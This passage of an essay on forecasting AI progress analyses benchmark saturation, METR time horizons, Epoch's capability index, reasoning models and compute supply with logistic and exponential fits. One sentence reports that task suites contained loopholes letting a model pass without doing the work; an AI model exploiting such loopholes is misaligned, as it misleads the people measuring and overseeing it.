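Suppose the ability of the best AI model starts at zero and rises by exactly one unit every year. Each year the newest model takes the same test, which has 20 questions at each of the difficulties 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The chance that a model of ability a correctly answers a question of difficulty d is

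p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 95% when it is three units higher. The table gives the expected scores on this test and on two variants. In one variant, the answer key is wrong for six questions, spread evenly over the difficulties. In the other, every question is five units harder.

| Year | Original test | With six wrong answers in the key | Harder test |
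|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 50.0 |

The score on the original test follows an S-curve with its midpoint in year 5. It rises by 33 points between years 4 and 6 but by less than 8 between years 8 and 10, although ability rises by two units in each period. On the harder test, the same models gain 31 points between years 8 and 10. The midpoint is the year when ability matches the average difficulty of the questions, and the ceiling is the number of questions. The steepness also depends partly on the test. The score takes 5.8 years to go from 10 to 90, but would take 4.4 years if every question had difficulty 5.

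This happened with MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems from 2021. The language models its creators tested solved between 3% and 7% of the problems. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved about 95%. Scores could then rise by only about five more points, but the models' mathematical ability kept growing. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has since set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capability index.

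Near the top of a test, the error rate is more informative than the score. In the example, errors on the original test fall from 9.2% to 1.5% between years 8 and 10, a sixfold improvement. With six wrong answers in the key, they fall only from 14.7% to 7.4%. A forecaster who did not know about the faulty key would think progress was slowing and the models were approaching a limit of about 94%.

Such faults are common even in carefully made tests. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Loopholes raise scores, so faults can also hide a real slowdown.

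### Combining tests into one scale

Researchers usually respond to a saturated test by writing a harder one. Scores on a combined scale such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can keep rising after some of the tests have stopped being useful, because the tests measure overlapping ranges of ability. In the example, models from years 6 to 8 get some questions right and some wrong on both the original and the harder test, so analysts can work out that the second is five units harder. They can then measure ability in the same units with either test, and their chart will show the steady rise in ability that produced the scores.

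An index like this has no top mark, but it needs questions that the best models sometimes get wrong. In year 5, one sitting of the original test measures a model's ability to within about half a unit (a 95% interval). By year 10 the margin is about 1.6 units, or more than a year and a half of progress, because almost every question has become too easy. If a model got full marks on every test in the index, its results would set a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound.

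A single score also averages over different fields. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, but in Lee's breakdown it scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A high overall score does not guarantee good results on work outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

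### The longest tasks in METR's suite

A time horizon is a length of time, so it has no maximum either. But METR can estimate it only from the tasks it has, and none of the 228 in the January 2026 suite was longer than 30 hours. Difficult tasks can quickly become easy for new models. On four machine-learning research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one task and all of its attempts at the other three.

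Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted success curve. METR tested this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

The published interval for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, is also lopsided. Its lower end is a little under half the 12-hour estimate, while its upper end is more than five times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite. The results were decent evidence that the model could handle tasks of several hours, but they gave little evidence of an upper limit on its ability.

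Repeated attempts at a task help less than independent ones would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A strong model's horizon therefore depends a lot on which of the few long tasks it happens to solve.

The lengths of those tasks are uncertain too, since METR had to estimate most of them. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. METR's timings also leave out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler calculates that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could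 not test this without more data from METR.

METR added the last model to its original public chart in May 2026. The chart's November successor uses longer tasks, but measuring capabilities is still difficult. The full title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Adding longer tasks postpones the problem, but the time people need to complete them grows quickly. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years. A 40-hour horizon today would become a 4,000-hour horizon in late 2028, which is about two years of one person's work. To time a person on a task that long by then, METR would need them to start now.

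### Uneven steps in difficulty

Longer tasks also raise the question of whether length still tracks difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. In the simpler of their two versions, the chance of success p depends on the human time t through

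ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is a steepness shared by all models, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, provided it never falls. The fitted curve is close to a straight line, apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

To check that the curve was not just fitting noise better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was inconclusive.

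A trend fitted across the flat stretch can be misleading. Suppose ability rises steadily, at a pace that normally doubles the horizon every six months, but between 2 and 30 minutes each doubling of task length adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. The horizon then goes from 2 minutes to 30 in about six months instead of almost two years, before returning to its usual pace. An exponential fitted to those six months would be far too steep. A logistic curve fitted later to the number of doublings could make the return to the usual pace look like the start of a plateau, even though ability rose steadily throughout.

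This problem affects METR's published horizons less than the example suggests. Nguyen and Fithian compared them with their own estimates of ability and found that, after rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so a short flat stretch has little effect on it. The published numbers are therefore somewhat inaccurate as horizons for models in the 2-to-15-minute range, but multiplying a horizon by a given factor still corresponds to roughly the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. The flat stretch is also a weaker explanation for the bend in METR's trend in early 2024, because the estimates of ability follow nearly the same path.

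Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall rise, but they warn that the increase in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again among tasks longer than those they studied. METR now measures the best models on tasks in that longer range. If week-long tasks turned out to be unusually hard for their length, horizons would level off for a while even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

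### Horizons on real work

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent the work people want AI to do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do not, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Naam compares these data with a forecast that converts Epoch's index scores into METR's time horizons and gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). When the same models are used on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

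The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), an 18 November report on how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of its results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

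These results are broadly consistent with Naam's figure. If METR's formula for success rates also applies to OpenAI's work, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate at about three hours imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's 50% horizon in November was about 40 hours, or 20 times as long. That gap is still very large, but much smaller than the factor of 133 that Naam emphasises.

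*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, had announced in September that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with this because it measures what agents do reliably. On the rough curve implied by those two results, they would still complete about one in five tasks of three working days.

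METR's explanations of its measure give several reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR also times people who are new to the task. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might take an experienced employee 30 minutes, so a company that timed its own staff would count it as a much shorter task.

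Naam also says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Progress may really have been slower than forecast. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction. But the choice of tasks could also partly explain the slower growth. OpenAI's September report says agents are handling increasingly complex work. If the two-hour tasks of October were harder than those of June, success at that length could stay flat while the models improved. Five months is also very short for estimating a growth rate.

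Naam responds to three criticisms of the argument, including that Epoch's index may not be the best basis for the comparison and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would have the same effect as faulty questions on a test, and the effect is large at an 80% success rate. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if every task is possible. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to less than 40 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

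The third criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders have little evidence to check this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

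## Reasoning models as a second curve

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Earlier language models got most of their ability from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For o1-preview, OpenAI added a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each mathematics or programming problem many times, a computer checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This teaches the model to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The model also writes much more text before it answers, which takes more computation, and letting it write for longer often improves the answer.

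The growth from reasoning models came from combining existing techniques, as it did with horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing. Ge and colleagues note that researchers had been prompting models to write out their steps since about 2022. Companies were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow instructions. A forecaster in 2023 could have named both techniques, but the test scores up to then contained no information about what they would do together.

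Some developers released a reasoning version and an ordinary version of the same model, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of the gain from reasoning. On Epoch AI's capability index, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained model and released a month later, scored 139.7. Of Alibaba's two July 2025 versions of Qwen3, the ordinary one scored 139.0 and the reasoning one 144.8. The record for models without reasoning was rising by about 6 points a year, so each of these gains equaled about a year of progress. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose January 2025 reasoning version scored only about one point more than the ordinary version from December.

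### Reports of a plateau in 2024

Before reasoning models arrived, many researchers believed capabilities were levelling off, according to Ge and colleagues. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

Scores on the index show how someone could have reached that view. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. A logistic curve fitted at that point could easily have put the ceiling at about 127. But over the following year, models without reasoning gained another 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5 at 137.6 in February 2025. Measurement error may partly explain the flat year, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 121 to 130.

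By this measure, ordinary models were improving quickly when the reports of a plateau came out. That doesn't prove that pretraining alone was still producing large gains, because developers also improved the later stages of training and could train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. The two curves are therefore harder to separate than the curves for oil from shale and oil from sandstone.

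### Epoch AI's test on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had really sped up. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of competition and research problems;
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

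Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one could bend once at a date chosen by the fitting program. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a curve that bent upwards slightly to a hyperbola that reached infinity on a fixed date.

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well, as earlier fits to time horizons showed, so Epoch tested each curve on data not used to fit it. For the capability index, Epoch first fitted the curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curve and measured the errors again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

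The way analysts count releases can affect such a test. If companies start releasing models more often, a chart of record scores can seem to rise faster even when ability is growing at the same rate. Epoch repeated the test with four versions of the data, including one with only the main numbered models from three companies and another with a value filled in for every day. It also removed observations to see whether the winner changed, and the broad conclusions stayed the same throughout.

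Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores, which then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

This is much better evidence for a second curve than a close fit to past data would be, but none of the eight curves had a ceiling, and Epoch did not allow any of the five steepening curves to bend downwards. The test could therefore show that a steeper trend predicted better than the old one, but not whether a logistic curve with a high ceiling would have predicted just as well.

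The winning curve also relied on information from outside the scores, because someone had to label each model as reasoning or not. Data ending in August 2024 would have included no reasoning models from which to estimate the second line. The test therefore shows that forecasters could use the new trend once it had begun, but gives no evidence that they could have predicted its start.

Epoch is cautious about the cause of the speedup because, within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that kind of task. This may explain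 why WeirdML shows no break, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest break.

### A bend before the technique

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the capability index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which seems too early for reasoning models to have caused it. The pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, although Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

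The early date may be a product of the method. Fitting two separate lines to Epoch's published scores puts reasoning models about 5 points above the others in September 2024. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other line 6, so they cross about seven months earlier, in February. A single connected line cannot include a jump, so it bends early to reach the higher scores in time, and the bend can fall months before the technique that caused it appeared.

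This doesn't rule out a real acceleration in early 2024. Ordinary models also improved quickly that year, and some of that improvement came before September. But if a new technique begins with a jump, a fitted bend is a poor way to date the start of its curve.

### The Wharton two-part model

Besides the single logistic curve that failed in 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a model with two parts. One is the base ability that a model gets from pretraining and other ordinary training, and the second is the effect of reasoning:

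h = γ1 · b(t) · (1 + γ2 · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released at time t, b and r are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, and γ1 and γ2 set their sizes. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. The fitted midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. According to this fit, reasoning kept overall growth going after base ability began to level off, and would soon level off too.

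Ge and colleagues also tried the model with exponential curves in place of the logistic ones. The mean squared error in minutes was 204 with logistic curves and 2,875 with exponential ones, which they take as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But the gap is weak evidence about which shape is right, because they fitted the curves to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to minimize the error in minutes. If γ2 is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's exponential, whose error was only 340, so a fit that minimized the error in minutes could have brought it down to 340 or less.

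The forecast is easier to test. Ge and colleagues report that their two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every 207 days from o3's horizon would give about 7 hours in early July on METR's original tasks, or 9 on the revised ones. Both logistic parts would have passed their midpoints by then, so each could at most double, and the horizon could grow less than fourfold, to at most 28 to 36 hours. The fitted model's actual ceiling was probably much lower, because base ability would already have completed most of its last doubling.

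In November METR put the horizon at about 40 hours. It used a different set of tasks, so the comparison with the upper bound is close. Still, the two-part model predicted that growth would be slowing by then, and its forecast was already too low in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was far above METR's old exponential.

### Products and sums

The two-part model multiplies its curves, whereas the oil models added theirs. Suppose a new technique raises an AI system's time horizon from 30 minutes to 120. It may have added 90 minutes or multiplied the horizon by four. If the horizon without the technique later rises to 60 minutes, the horizon with it would be 150 minutes in the first case and 240 in the second.

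| Horizon without the technique | If it adds 90 minutes | If it multiplies by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 105 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 120 |
| 60 minutes | 150 | 240 |

Oil from fractured shale adds to the output of older fields. If the older US fields had produced nothing in 2024, shale would still have yielded 8.9 million barrels a day. Some other oil techniques multiply a field's output. For example, flooding an old field so that it yields half of its oil instead of a third raises its total yield by 50%, regardless of the field's size.

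For reasoning, multiplication is the more natural assumption, since a model that knows very little gains little from thinking for longer. The effect of errors in long tasks also supports multiplication. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. A technique that halves the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, whatever length it started from. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this is only a rough argument. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their own assumption needs much more testing.

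Growth rates also combine differently in products and sums. The growth rates of a product's factors roughly add up, while a sum grows at the average of its parts' rates, weighted by size. In 2010, the US produced 0.8 million barrels a day of tight oil and 4.7 million of other oil. If tight oil grew by 50% in a year and the rest fell by 1%, the total would grow by only 6%. A product whose two factors changed by the same percentages would grow by 49%. A new factor can therefore change a trend much sooner than a new source of oil can.

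It does so only if it is already having a noticeable effect. While γ2 · r is still close to zero, the bracket in the Wharton formula is close to 1, and the second curve is as hard to see as tight oil was in 2007. But the public series for reasoning models began with a jump, because OpenAI had developed the technique before releasing it.

Multiplying curves also multiplies the uncertainty about their ceilings. If each of two ceilings could be twice as high as estimated, the ceiling of their product could be four times as high, while the ceiling of their sum could be only twice as high.

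### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues support their forecast with a theorem about products of logistic curves. They take a fixed number k of factors, all with the same growth rate and with midpoints spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

They prove that f grows exponentially before the first midpoint, more slowly up to the last one, and then levels off. This happens because each factor's proportional growth rate is 1 minus the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. In a product these rates add, so the total growth rate is k minus the sum of the fractions. The table gives an example with three factors and α = 4.

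| Time x | Fractions of the ceilings reached | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 50%, 2%, 0% | 2.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 98%, 50%, 2% | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 100%, 98%, 50% | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 100%, 100%, 98% | 0.02 | 38 |

The growth rate falls throughout. The paper is confusing on this point, because it describes the middle phase as "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration. Its own approximation for that phase is

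f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the last midpoint.

Measured time horizons instead grew faster over time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The fitted two-part model can speed up like this because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears, but the product in the theorem cannot, because all its factors grow at full speed from the start. The theorem therefore describes a different process from the one Ge and colleagues fitted, and gives their fit little support.

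The final plateau comes from the assumption that k is fixed. Suppose instead that each new technique eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight, and that a new one arrives every 21 months. Each technique's contribution levels off, but the horizon doubles every seven months on average for as long as new techniques keep arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their own model plateaus only if breakthroughs stop, and they see METR's exponential as a forecast that breakthroughs will continue. Which of these will happen cannot be settled mathematically.

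### Counting AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) add logistic curves together, as the oil forecasters did. They fit three curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, one for each wave of AI research. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. The third has a ceiling of 1,665 systems, compared with 79 for the first two combined. They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

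The fit has an R² of 0.9996, but a cumulative count can only rise, and a model with three curves can follow almost any rising series. The data stop before the third curve's midpoint, when it has reached 42% of its ceiling. Jin and colleagues use the logistic shape to date the decline. They measure the width of the wave from its rise and add the same width after the midpoint, so the forecast depends on the fall being as gradual as the rise.

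They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two, and the results show how uncertain the ceiling is. In 2023 these curves add up to about 768 systems, close to the 771 from the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to only about 1,255 systems, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,744. All three groups also have midpoints before 2023, so their combined growth should already have been slowing when the curve for the total was still speeding up. Dividing the same systems into groups should not change the forecast this much.

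As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, and again found a midpoint in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because more money and more researchers raise both counts, and logistic fits tend to put the midpoint near the end of the data anyway. For papers on language, the fit puts the fastest growth in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

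A larger problem is that neither count measures ability. Barrels of oil are similar enough to add up meaningfully, but a count of AI systems gives a chess program from the 1990s the same weight as o1. Companies could release fewer systems, or publish fewer papers about them, while each new system improved on the last by more than ever. Jin and colleagues may be right that the number of notable systems will grow more slowly in the 2030s, but that would not show whether the systems themselves had stopped improving.

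### When reinforcement learning uses much of the compute

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a LessWrong post written soon after METR's January 2026 revision, makes a more direct argument for a slowdown. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post suggests that companies achieved the faster growth by raising reinforcement learning's share of their training compute from a low level. Once that share is large, the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

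For example, suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If the company increases the compute for reinforcement learning 40-fold a year, its share rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only fourfold a year. In practice the slowdown would come earlier, because the company also needs compute for pretraining.

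The post expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 and described a scenario in which the doubling time returned from 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. Even then, horizons would stay roughly ten times as long as on the old trend, because the second curve would have produced almost seven doublings in two years instead of about three and a half.

Some early signs supported this view. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had noticed that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps. Some people had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was under four hours. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that 80% time horizons had grown quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope.

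The measurements from late 2026 do not show a return to the old pace. METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A rougher check is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, and eight months of growth from there would give about 26 hours at the slow pace and 58 at the fast one. METR's figure of about 40 hours is halfway between them, measured in doublings. But if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 7 hours, as METR found when it excluded the public tasks, growth since February has been slightly faster than the fast pace.

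Scores on Epoch's index are also close to the faster trend. A line through the record scores of reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches about 166 at the beginning of October, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored. The record rose by less than one point between late April and early August, so a forecaster could easily have seen a plateau during that period.

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI help with research accounts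 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Public models provide weaker evidence of steady acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these models' scores alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for steady acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

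The compute-share argument could be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress, because gains from reinforcement learning may already be slowing while help from AI makes up the difference. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may still have room to grow. A forecaster would need to know how companies divide their compute to tell which is happening. Anthropic showed METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area, but the public version of METR's report is heavily redacted.

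## Compute trends and limits estimated from outside the curve

Hubbert took the ceiling for US oil from geologists and used the production record only to date the peak. Forecasters of compute can try the same approach by estimating the supply of chips, electricity, money and text without using past compute growth. Text is most like oil, because people have written a finite amount of it. Chips, electricity and money are flows, which companies can increase by building or earning more.

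### The main series in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chip capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity sold each quarter, in 2023 | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
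| Chip capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| All chip capacity sold to date, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the figures for quarterly sales, and Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives those for total capacity and agents. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more, but Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025.

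Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold. So far, the leading developers have increased their compute faster than the supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total, so a long-range forecast depends mainly on chip supply.

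### Fitting a ceiling to chip sales

The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth looks like the upper part of an S-curve. If the 2023 pace was the early growth rate r, then r is ln 6, or 1.79 per year. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls to r(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. The present rate is ln 2.5, or 0.92, so p is about 49%, and quarterly sales could only about double before levelling off.

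A fuller fit can use Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's and Google's sales. Epoch has no figures for other makers before 2024, and they supplied about a quarter of the total when it began counting them, so including them would exaggerate growth. The two companies' combined sales rose from 0.09 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 3.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The table shows logistic curves with various ceilings, fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly figures, and an exponential curve fitted the same way. Sales are in millions of H100-equivalents per quarter.

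| Ceiling | Typical miss | Forecast for Q2 2026 | Forecast for Q2 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (best fit) | 13% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 15% | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 17% | 7.6 | 18 |
| None | 18% | 10 | 126 |

The curves fit almost equally well, but their forecasts for 2028 differ by a factor of 28. A formal test would favour the lower ceilings but overstate the evidence for them, because the errors come in runs, as they did in the fits to oil production. The sales figures are also estimates, and most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

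The best-fitting ceiling was soon too low. If Nvidia's and Google's sales grew at the market's 2.5-fold pace, they sold about 6.3 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2026, 40% more than that ceiling allows.

The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so 2.5-fold growth is close to normal and 2023 was the exception. Epoch AI links that year's surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. The logistic fit seems to have gone wrong by treating the surge as the natural early growth rate and the return to normal as saturation. Growth shows some signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

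Total compute could also keep growing after quarterly chip sales stopped rising, because most AI chips already sold still work, whereas most of the oil already produced is gone. Epoch's figures imply total sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, with roughly 7.6 million sold in the latest quarter. If sales stayed at that level, companies would add about 30 million in the next year, almost doubling the total, and growth would slow to about 50% the year after.

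### Chips, electricity and money

The scarcest input limits the rate of chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the scarcest inputs in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit), not the processors. Manufacturers can relieve these shortages by building more production lines, but this takes time. Better designs also raise the limit on total computing power by making each chip more powerful. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

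Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly because new power plants and grid connections often take years. AI chips and the equipment around them already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency study that finds power grids barely keeping up and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

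The amount of compute those sites could support depends on how efficient the chips are, so compute could still grow under a fixed limit on electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data center needs about twice as much power as its chips alone, so 50 gigawatts could run about 36 million H100s. Google's TPU v7 needs only about 410 watts per H100-equivalent, so the same sites could provide about 61 million H100-equivalents.

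But efficiency would have to improve very fast to remove the limit. If chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, it would be 39 times as large, and running it on twice today's power would require chips about 20 times as efficient. The agency's forecast and the recent trend in chip sales are very unlikely to both hold until 2030 unless companies leave many chips unused.

Epoch AI expects annual investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Investment by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At those rates, compute purchases grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate of 2.5. By June, Epoch projected that these companies would invest more in the third quarter than their operations would bring in.

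Nobody knows how large a share of world output investors would commit. If spending grew 70% a year, it would reach a limit of 5% in about three years and a limit of 10% in a little over four. Doubling the limit makes little difference to the date, just as Hubbert's two estimates of recoverable oil gave similar dates for peak production.

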